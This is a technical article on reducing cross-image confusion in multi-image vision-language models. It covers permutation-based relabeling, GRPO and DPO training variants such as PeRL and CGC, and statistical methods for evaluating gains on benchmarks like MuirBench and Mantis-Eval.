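Updating the question only requires changing the image number. If the question stays the same, it needs a new answer, the colour of the car in A, which the dataset may not contain. But the model then sees the same words with a different correct answer, so it can't answer from the text alone. When the answer is an image number, as in "Which image shows the white car?", the answer changes from Image 2 to Image 3.

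The renumbering is easy to get wrong. Programs often store a new order as a list of old positions, here 3, 1, 2. Image 2 becomes Image 3 because 2 is third in that list. Using the list's second entry as the new number would wrongly make it Image 1, since that entry is the old number of the image now in second place. With two images, both methods give the same result, so testing on pairs won't reveal the mistake. The software also has to replace all the numbers at once. If it changes "Image 1" to "Image 2" and then every "Image 2" to "Image 3", references to both images become "Image 3".

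The answers to some questions depend on the order of the images even though the questions don't name an image. *Lost in Space?* (2026) tests whether models can tell how the camera moved between two pictures. Swapping the pictures reverses the correct answer, but when the researchers swapped them in 300 questions, GPT-5 reversed its answer only 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer can still train on reordered questions of this kind, because a simple rule gives the new answer.

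### How PeRL prepares its questions

*PeRL* (2025), short for Permutation-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning, applies this idea to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The multi-image questions come from Mantis-Instruct, the training data of Jiang and colleagues, and go through four steps:

1. Software selects questions by type and number of images.
2. GPT-4o turns open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones, which software can mark.
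3. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers each question ten times, and the researchers use its accuracy to select a harder set. The average falls from 78% to 38%.
4. GPT-4o judges whether the correct answer would have to change if only the order of the images changed.

The label for the new order is then

$$\hat{y} = S \cdot y + (1 - S) \cdot \Lambda(y, \sigma)$$

Here *y* is the original answer and σ is the new order. If GPT-4o judges that the answer stays the same, *S* is 1 and the formula keeps *y*. Otherwise *S* is 0 and the function Λ converts the answer, for example by replacing an image number. The formula leaves the question's wording unchanged, although the paper also describes rephrasing the text to fit the new order.

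The accuracy of the labels depends on GPT-4o's judgement, and *PeRL* gives no error rate for it. If GPT-4o wrongly decides that the answer to a question about Image 2 of three never changes, the model will usually be rewarded for a wrong answer in four of the five possible new orders, because those four put a different image second. Many questions may be at risk of this error, since most of those that Paruchuri and colleagues checked in the related Mantis-Eval benchmark referred to images by position. Searching the text for image numbers and words such as "second" would be an easy additional check.

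### Group-relative policy optimization

PeRL doesn't use preference pairs. It trains with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question several times and a program scores each answer. In PeRL, the score depends on whether the answer is correct and in the required format. Each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

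$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_k$ is the reward of answer *k*, and $\bar{r}$ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy keep the model from changing too fast.

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers prepared beforehand. In GRPO, the model generates new answers throughout training, so it learns from its current mistakes and nobody has to write a rejected answer. But generating these answers takes more computation, and a program must be able to score them, which is easy for multiple-choice questions but hard for long image descriptions.

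The formula also explains the difficulty filter. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. When the model gets a question right 90% of the time, all twelve answers in a group are correct about 28% of the time. Selecting hard questions risks including some that look hard only because the dataset's answer is wrong.

### One baseline for several orders

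Standard GRPO compares only answers to an identical input. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026), which deals with altered versions of single images, points out that this comparison misses inconsistencies between versions. PeRL therefore puts the answers from all the image orders into one group. With six answers to the original order and six to a new one, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from all twelve.

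Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The model gets all six answers right in the original order but only two of six in the new one. The advantages are then:

| Answers | Separate groups | One shared group |
|---|---|---|
| Original order, 6 correct | 0 | +0.71 |
| New order, 2 correct | +1.41 | +0.71 |
| New order, 4 wrong | −0.71 | −1.41 |

Sharing the baseline doubles the penalty for mistakes in the difficult order but halves the reward for getting it right. The benefit is clearer when the model is always right in one order and always wrong in the other, because separate groups would then produce no signal, while a shared group gives advantages of +1 and −1. The signal is still limited, because the model can learn what to avoid from six wrong answers in the new order but has no correct answer there to learn from.

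The shared baseline also contains no reward for agreement. The model earns its reward for being right in each order, and pooling changes how strongly each answer counts. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) adds such a reward for different versions of a question about one image:

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{con}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for accuracy and $r_{\text{con}}$ is the reward for agreeing with the answers to equivalent questions. If both are 0 or 1, γ should be below 1. Otherwise a consistent wrong answer would earn at least as much as a correct answer that the model gives to only one version of the question. A developer could use the same reward for image order, as long as the program relabels the answers before comparing them.

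Each answer must also stay paired with the image order that produced it. The answer "Image 3" may be correct when the images are ordered C, A, B, but treating it as an answer to A, B, C would teach the model an error. PeRL therefore calculates every update from the reordered input. An earlier method, NoisyRollout, could calculate its updates from the original image because it distorts images without reordering them, which leaves the correct answers unchanged.

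### What reordering added

The training set contains 22,000 multi-image questions and 36,000 single-image questions from school mathematics. The main settings are:

- **Orders:** the original and one random reordering, with six answers to each.
- **Passes through the data:** 2.
- **Learning rate:** 0.000001.
- **Penalty for moving away from the frozen copy:** 0.01.
- **Reordering over time:** the probability of reordering falls steadily during training.

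To test the number of orders, the researchers kept the total at twelve answers per question and divided them among one to four orders. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two rows, calculated from the published scores, average the five multi-image benchmarks above them and three single-image mathematics benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO, original order only | 1 reordering | 2 reorderings | 3 reorderings |
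|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis-Eval | 70.8 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 74.1 |
| BLINK | 55.2 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| MMIU | 52.0 | 52.3 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| ReMI | 36.4 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
| MV-Math | 20.4 | 24.0 | 25.7 | 24.5 | 23.3 |
| Multi-image average | 47.0 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 49.0 |
| Single-image average | 46.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 50.2 | 48.1 |

Training with one reordering raised the multi-image average by 4.3 points. GRPO without reordering raised it by 2.8, so reordering contributed roughly a third of the gain. The best evidence comes from MMIU, where a gain of 2.0 points on 11,698 questions means about 230 more correct answers. The gain on Mantis-Eval is a single answer. *PeRL* lists a different ReMI score, 43.4%, in its main results for what seems to be the same model, so scores may vary by a point or two between runs or tests.

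The single-image average also rose by 1.1 points with one reordering, even though a single image has no order to change. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than reduced position bias, such as more varied training data or chance.

Training with three reorderings of the images did worse than training with none. However, each order then received only three answers instead of twelve, so the result doesn't show that more variety is harmful. An experiment with six answers for every order would separate the effect of variety from the effect of fewer answers per order, but it would require more answers in total.

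The paper claims that reordering images encourages the model to learn representations that don't depend on their order, but it reports no test of whether the trained model's answers stay the same when the order changes.

### Compositional Grounded Contrast

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CGC*, also use GRPO but require the model to state where it found each object. The method, Compositional Grounded Contrast, builds its questions from single-image datasets in which people have labelled objects and drawn boxes around them. It produces two kinds of input in equal numbers:

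- **Unrelated images:** the software combines randomly chosen images, and a template asks the model to find a labelled object among them.
- **Views of one object:** the software crops an image twice around the same object, once closely and once with more of its surroundings. It adds the original image and asks the model to find the object in all of them.

The software shuffles the images in both cases. Randomly chosen images already come in a random order, so the shuffle matters more for the crops. Without it, the model could learn, for example, that the close-up always comes second. Each set appears in only one order, whereas PeRL compares answers to the same set in different orders.

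The model writes out its reasoning, then gives an image number, a label and a box for each object. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum \text{IoU}}{\max(N_{\text{predicted}},\, N_{\text{correct}})} + R_{\text{format}}$$

IoU (intersection over union) is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1. The sum runs over the best matches between predicted and correct boxes, which can match only if they have the same image number. *N* is the number of boxes, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise.

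Suppose the car is in Image 2. A valid answer with the right image number and an IoU of 0.8 earns 1.8. If the model adds a second, wrong box, the reward falls to 1.4. If it draws a perfect box but assigns it to Image 3, it earns only the 1 point for format. The reward therefore directly penalises attribution to the wrong image, which an ordinary DPO loss can't do. However, a randomly chosen distractor could contain a second car that nobody has labelled, and the model would lose points for finding it.

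Zheng and colleagues converted about 72,000 single-image examples into 36,000 multi-image ones and generated eight answers per question. The table gives scores for Qwen3-VL-8B in per cent. MIG-Bench asks models to locate objects across several images:

| Training | MIG-Bench | VLM2-Bench | MuirBench | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 66.8 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| Full method | 67.6 | 73.8 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
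| No unrelated images | 59.5 | 69.2 | 63.1 | 68.7 |
| No views of one object | 55.0 | 69.0 | 62.7 | 67.7 |
| No image numbers in answers | 62.6 | 68.7 | 64.3 | 69.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.1 | 65.9 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

Part of the 23.9-point gain on MIG-Bench comes from training on the same kind of task. The 2.9-point gain on MuirBench is a better measure of general multi-image ability. Requiring image numbers added 5.0 points on MIG-Bench, so about four fifths of the gain there didn't depend on explicit attribution. On VLM2-Bench, the requirement accounted for 5.1 of the 7.1 points gained.

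The comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning may be uneven. Zheng and colleagues say that both methods used 24,000 examples, but the scores they list for reinforcement learning are identical to those of the final model, which was trained on 36,000. None of their ablations removes the shuffling, so its effect is unknown.

### Training a model with shared positions

Cheng and colleagues use shared positions and blocked attention to make answers nearly independent of order, rather than relying on the model to learn that order is irrelevant. These changes can lower accuracy. To recover it, they use distillation, training a copy of the model with the new structure to reproduce the original model's answer probabilities. They apply LoRA to the attention layers only and train on about 1,600 questions in their original order.

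The training gave shared positions to the answer options, not the images, yet the result also worked for images. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly in both image orders:

| Model | Questions | Original model | Shared positions | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Books | 71.2 | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes/no | 64.5 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Books | 57.5 | 83.0 | 86.9 |
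| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Yes/no | 57.0 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Books | 48.4 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Yes/no | 70.5 | 75.6 | 75.8 |

Changing the structure produced most of the improvement. Distillation added 2.0 to 6.5 points on the 153 book questions and only 0.2 on the 1,000 yes/no questions.

Another experiment used supervised fine-tuning with randomly ordered answer options and the same structure. Averaged over eight tasks, most of which don't involve image order, the share of questions answered correctly in every order was 2.0 to 4.2 points lower than with distillation. This is weak evidence against shuffling, because the fine-tuning also updated every parameter of the language model and used a different loss. No run trained the ordinary structure on shuffled images, which would have shown whether reordering alone is enough.

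### Order-swapped preference pairs

Reordering can also supply the rejected answers for DPO. In the example with three cars, "white" is the correct answer about Image 2 for the order A, B, C, and "red" is correct for C, A, B. Each can serve as the rejected answer for the other order:

| Order | Question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | What colour is the car in Image 2? | The car is white. | The car is red. |
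| C, A, B | What colour is the car in Image 2? | The car is red. | The car is white. |

There appears to be no published test of pairs whose inputs contain the same images in different orders, so the method described here combines existing parts. SymMPO's pair loss, which has one term for each input, works unchanged if the second input contains the reordered images instead of a different image.

The loss starts at 1.39. With β at 0.1, it rises to 1.45 if the model learns to favour "white" by 5 in log-ratio regardless of the order, and falls to 0.95 if the model learns to favour the correct answer by 5 in each order. Only a model that connects the image number with the right image can reduce both terms.

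A simpler version would keep one answer and compare its probability under the two image orders. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this kind of loss for a preferred and a rejected image. Unlike a loss that uses two answers, this one has the normalising problem that Liu and colleagues identified.

The pairs need images that allow the same question but have different answers. If both cars are white, the chosen and rejected answers are identical. VQAv2 is a possible source, since it contains many images with the same question. With three suitable images, the developer can rotate them so that each is Image 2 once. Each rotation has one correct answer and two wrong answers from the other images, so the three rotations give six pairs. The developer should then repeat this for questions about Image 1 and Image 3 so that the training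 doesn't favour one position.

These pairs target sequence confusion, but they can't correct position bias on questions whose answer is the same in every order, such as the total number of dogs. For those, the developer can show the model the images in several orders and look for questions it gets right in one order and wrong in another. The correct answer becomes the chosen response and the wrong answer becomes the rejected one, and the pair uses the image order that caused the mistake. Both answers come from the same model, so they should be similar in style.

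Some evidence suggests that rejected answers made by software can help. *S2H-DPO* (Shukla, Jandial and Ross, 2026) creates some of its rejected answers by reversing a label, for example from "Yes" to "No" in a question about whether people in different photographs are related. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 43.7% on three multi-image benchmarks before training, 46.9% after learning only from the chosen answers and 49.0% after DPO with both chosen and rejected answers. The data also includes other kinds of rejected answers, so the 2.1-point difference between the last two scores doesn't measure the effect of label reversal alone.

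In the same study's rough comparison on Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO scored higher than DPO on BLINK (61.3% against 53.9%) and NLVR2 (61.7% against 50.6%) but lower on Mantis-Eval (70.6% against 81.7%). These figures are correct only if two column headings in the published comparison are swapped, as the paper's main results suggest. Shukla and colleagues attribute GRPO's uneven results to its sensitivity to the reward and training settings. Order-swapped pairs do not require that tuning, and developers can try them with any existing DPO software.

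## Testing whether a trained model confuses images less

After training with any of these methods, a model may score higher on multi-image benchmarks and still confuse images as often as before. A developer who wants to know has to measure confusion directly, in this order:

1. Choose the models to compare and fix the test conditions.
2. Place the target image in every position.
3. Vary the number of distractors and how much they resemble the target.
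4. Check that the model still answers questions about single images.

### Fixing the comparison

Every model in the test should receive the same images in the same format, with the same prompt and the same rule for extracting its answer. The untrained model should be rerun too, because published scores depend on these conditions. Jiang and colleagues measured 31.3% for LLaVA-1.5 on Mantis-Eval with the images joined side by side into one picture, while Liu and colleagues measured 41.9% in the MIA-DPO experiments with the images entered separately. The 10.6-point gap is more than four times the gain from MIA-DPO training on this benchmark.

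The same problem may affect the MIA-DPO results. Liu and colleagues list 37.1% on BLINK and 36.0% on MVBench for the untrained model, the same scores Jiang and colleagues got with joined images. If Liu and colleagues reused those scores, part of the gain on these two benchmarks comes from entering the images separately. Reuse would also explain why every version of LLaVA-1.5 they trained, including the three trained on single images, beat the untrained model on MVBench by at least two points. The match could be a coincidence, but without these two benchmarks, MIA-DPO's average gain for LLaVA-1.5 falls from 3.0 points to 1.9.

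### Positions and distractors

Suppose a developer has 300 questions such as "What colour is the car in Image 2?" With sets of two, four and eight images, the target image can appear in 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 positions, so each question produces 14 inputs. Using two kinds of distractor doubles this to 28 inputs per question, or 8,400 in total. When calculating uncertainty, the developer still has only 300 independent questions.

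One kind of distractor could show another car in a different colour, which allows both sequence confusion and element interference. The other could show a red motorcycle, which mainly tests for element interference. MIA-DPO adds randomly chosen images, so a model might learn to separate unrelated scenes but still mix up two similar cars.

Only one distractor should support a wrong answer, however many images there are. If seven distractors each showed a vehicle in a different colour, almost any wrong colour would match one of them by chance. The other distractors can show scenes without vehicles or strong colours. It also helps to record whether the conflicting distractor comes before or after the target, because the target's tokens can take in information from that distractor only if it comes first.

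Min and colleagues similarly varied the number of images, using 2, 4, 8 and 10 for the same underlying question. Eight images would be a useful test for MIA-DPO, whose training sequences contain at most five.

The test images should not appear in the training data. LLaVA-665k, the source of the MIA-DPO questions, includes images from COCO, a widely used collection of photographs. Min and colleagues' existence and counting questions also use COCO images, so a developer should check for overlap before training on one set and testing on the other.

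### Checking single images

The confusion rate counts only questions that the model answers correctly when shown the target image alone. If training makes the model worse at single images, difficult questions drop out of the count, and the rate can fall without any improvement in how the model handles multiple images.

For example, an untrained model answers 180 questions correctly with the target image alone and confuses images on 24 of them, a rate of 13.3%. After training, it fails 30 of the 180 with the target alone, including 12 of the 24 it used to confuse. It still confuses images on the other 12, so its rate is 12 out of 150, or 8%. But the untrained model's rate on those 150 questions was also 8%. A fair comparison uses only questions that both models answer correctly with the target alone, with single-image accuracy reported separately.

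### What the general benchmarks contain

Jiang and colleagues list these figures for the five benchmarks. BLINK's are for its validation set, about half of the full benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions | Average number of images | Score from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 1,901 | 1.9 | 38.1 |
| MuirBench | 2,600 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Mantis-Eval | 217 | 2.5 | 23.0 |
| NLVR2 | 6,967 | 2.0 | 48.9 |
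| MVBench | 4,000 | 8.0 | 27.3 |

BLINK tests perception through tasks that *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) describes, such as judging which of two points in an image has the darker surface and working out how a camera moved between two views. About two fifths of the questions contain only one image, so at most about three fifths can involve confusion between images.

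MuirBench has 12 tasks. Judging by the descriptions that Wang and colleagues give, six of them require the model to know which image contains what:

| Task | Questions |
|---|---|
| Matching images with text | 464 |
| Spotting differences | 340 |
| Finding photographs of the same building | 292 |
| Finding images that share an attribute | 196 |
| Locating an object and answering a question about it | 84 |
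| Putting images in order | 64 |

Together they make up 1,440 questions, or 55% of the benchmark. Half are unanswerable variants, which leaves 720 questions, or 28% of the benchmark, where the model has to tell the images apart to find a correct answer. This classification is rough because some counting questions are also about each image separately.

NLVR2 consists of true-or-false sentences about pairs of photographs. Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, showed people four pairs of similar photographs and asked for a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the others. Most sentences therefore appear with both answers, so a model can't do well from the text alone. Some sentences depend on which image is which, such as whether there are more birds in the left image than in the right. A model could judge others,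 such as whether two trains are travelling in the same direction, without knowing which photograph each train is in.

Mantis-Eval has multiple-choice and short-answer questions on topics such as comparing sizes and weights. Jiang and colleagues say it tests both reasoning and co-reference, but they don't sort the questions into those two categories.

*MVBench* (2023) tests video understanding, with tasks such as recognising changes of state and fine-grained poses. Jiang and colleagues take eight frames from each video. The frames all show the same scene, so confusing two of them would often leave the answer unchanged, unless the question depends on when something happened.

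### Why a higher average says little about confusion

Confusion probably causes only a small part of the errors on these benchmarks. Wang and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's errors on MuirBench by cause and did not list taking content from the wrong image as a category, although it could explain some of the missed details or counting mistakes. If confusion caused a tenth of the errors of a model that scores 60%, training that halved confusion would raise the score by only two points.

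Other changes, such as recognising more of MuirBench's unanswerable questions, can have a larger effect. GPT-4o was 26.8 points less accurate on these than on the answerable ones. Models had particular trouble with the 526 of the 1,300 unanswerable questions that Wang and colleagues made by removing the correct option.

LLaVA-1.5 is also a poor starting point for measuring gains. Its 37.1% on BLINK was slightly below chance, and its 52.1% on NLVR2 was only about three points above. An increase from this level may only show that the model has begun to use the images or follow the answer format.

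Training on similar questions can also raise a model's NLVR2 score. CcDPO, CAPL and PeRL all take questions from Mantis-Instruct, which contains about 86,000 NLVR2 training examples. Unless those examples were left out, models trained with these methods may have seen the same kind of question that the benchmark contains.

Finally, the five-benchmark average gives every benchmark the same weight regardless of size, so one question on Mantis-Eval moves it as much as 32 questions on NLVR2.

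Min and colleagues' benchmark is more relevant because a third of its question patterns require choosing the image that fits a description. Models averaged 34.2% on these questions. But this score also depends on recognising the object, so it can't replace a confusion rate.

### Scores of newer models

When Wang and colleagues released MuirBench in June 2024, GPT-4o had the highest score of any model, 68.0%, while people scored 93.2%. Qwen3-VL-8B, the much smaller open model that Zheng and colleagues trained in 2026, scored 66.4%.

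Paruchuri and colleagues measured how often newer commercial models changed their answers but not how accurate those models were on the full benchmarks, so their results don't show how much the newest models could still improve on them.

### Sampling error on Mantis-Eval

A benchmark is a sample of all the questions its authors could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is

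$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.419 \times 0.581}{217}} \approx 0.034$$

This is the untrained LLaVA-1.5 on Mantis-Eval. MIA-DPO raised its score from 41.9% to 44.2%, or from 91 correct answers to 96. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{3.35^2 + 3.37^2} \approx 4.8 \text{ points}$$

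The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 2.3 points, or five questions, would then run from about −7 to +12 points, so the gain is no evidence of improvement. Changing the weight of the NLL term from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the same score by eight questions, from 46.1% to 42.4%.

InternLM-XC2.5's score rose from 49.3% to 60.4%, a gain of 24 questions, or 2.3 standard errors. A gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But it is the largest of ten gains, from two models on five benchmarks. If training had no effect and the ten results were independent, at least one gap this unlikely would occur about 18% of the time.

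The same model's 4.5-point gain on NLVR2 is stronger evidence that training changed something, because it is about six standard errors if the questions are independent. They may not be, since the 6,967 questions use only 1,995 different sentences. But even if the model got the questions that share a sentence either all right or all wrong, the gain would still be about three standard errors.

### Comparing answers to the same questions

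Both models answer the same questions, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the trained model gets right and *c* the number that only the untrained model gets right. The difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. The calculation for separate sets allows for one model drawing easier questions than the other, which can't happen when both answer the same questions. The paired standard error is therefore smaller whenever the models tend to succeed on the same questions, as two versions of one model usually do.

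If training had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. This is the idea behind McNemar's test. The published totals give *b* − *c* but not *b* and *c* themselves, so these examples use possible values:

| Gain | Only trained model right | Only untrained model right | Chance of a gap this large without a real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 questions | 5 | 0 | 6% |
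| 5 questions | 25 | 20 | 55% |
| 24 questions | 42 | 18 | 0.3% |
| 24 questions | 62 | 38 | 2% |

The second row has a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.8 without pairing. The gain of 24 questions is convincing if the models disagree on few questions, but becomes less so as disagreements increase. Researchers could show how often the models disagree by publishing each model's answer to every question.

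Even when two models are compared question by question, a small benchmark can miss a small gain. If the models disagree on 20% of the questions, you need about 3,000 questions to detect a true gain of 2.3 points four times out of five.

These calculations also don't account for random variation between training runs. A developer who wants to compare two methods, not just two trained models, should train a model with each method at least three times, using different random starting conditions.

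### Control runs

Suppose the confusion rate has fallen by more than chance can explain. Three further runs can identify the cause. They should use the same questions, the same number of training steps and the same test as the full method:

| Control run | If it does as well as the full method |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on the chosen answers alone | The rejected answers added nothing |
| The same number of pairs, with rejected answers picked at random | The rule for selecting rejected answers added nothing |
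| The untrained model with a correction at inference | Developers could get the benefit without training |

Training on good answers alone can raise benchmark scores substantially. Jiang and colleagues trained Idefics2 on their co-reference examples, which contain no rejected answers, and its average on five benchmarks rose from 53.5% to 60.6%. The largest gain was on MVBench, from 29.7% to 49.4%, even though phrases such as "For the second image" have little to do with video. Idefics2 initially scored close to chance on MVBench, so it may mainly have learned to handle many images or the answer format.

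A better control for CcDPO than random rejected answers would replace the swapped description with a description of an image that isn't in the input. A model can learn to reject that description because it matches none of the input images, without learning which image is which. If this control reduced confusion as much as swapping does, swapping would have no special value.

General preference training doesn't seem to be enough to reduce cross-image confusion. In Min and colleagues' results, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave scored 32.2% with DPO training and 30.9% without it, while InternVL3.5-8B went from 36.9% to 35.5% after its preference training. Neither model's training was designed to prevent this confusion, and the scores cover other errors too.

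A developer can use SoFt Attention, from Tian and colleagues, for the correction at inference. Its typical gain is close to MIA-DPO's for LLaVA-1.5, although the models and benchmarks differ. The developer should choose the strength of the correction on separate questions. The correction is also worth applying to the trained model, because it and the training may fix different errors.

### How other failures appear in the results

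Training can reduce confusion and damage something else, or change the score without changing either. Each problem leaves a different pattern:

| Problem | Pattern in the results | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | More details correct, but also more details wrong | Count errors per detail, and compare answer lengths |
| Broken answer format | Accuracy falls on some benchmarks but not on others with similar content | Count the answers that the software can't read |
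| Lost sensitivity to order | Answers change less after shuffling, but video scores fall | Reverse the images where this should reverse the answer |
| Weaker comparison | Fewer confused answers, but lower scores on NLVR2 and on spotting differences | Report questions about one image and about several separately |

If a model used to mention ten details and put one in the wrong image, and now mentions twenty and puts two in the wrong image, its number of errors has doubled but its error rate hasn't changed. Long answers can also cause scoring errors. Wang and colleagues' program takes the first valid option it finds, so if an answer discusses option A before choosing C, the program would record it as "A".

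The same program picks a random option when it finds none in the model's answer, which can hide formatting errors. If a model gets 60% of its readable answers right but a fifth of its answers are unreadable, it scores about 53% on MuirBench. Software that counts unreadable answers as wrong would give 48%. Either way, a developer who sees only the total could mistake a formatting problem for worse image understanding.

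NLVR2 can be used to test whether a model has lost sensitivity to order. If "the left photograph has more birds than the right one" is true of a pair, it becomes false when the photographs are swapped. A model that ignores order gives the same answer both times, so it scores exactly 50% on such pairs. The same model would look perfectly consistent in a shuffling test that wrongly included these questions.

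A model is particularly at risk of getting worse at comparing images when every training question is about one image, because it can learn to ignore the rest. Jiang and colleagues saw this pattern with Idefics2. Training it on the co-reference examples raised its Mantis-Eval score from 48.9% to 57.1% but lowered its NLVR2 score from 86.9% to 84.5%. Adding examples that compare images brought NLVR2 back to 85.9%, and adding reasoning examples, which include NLVR2's own training questions, raised it to 89.6%. Idefics2 had already trained on NLVR2, so part of the initial drop may be forgetting rather than a loss of the ability to compare.
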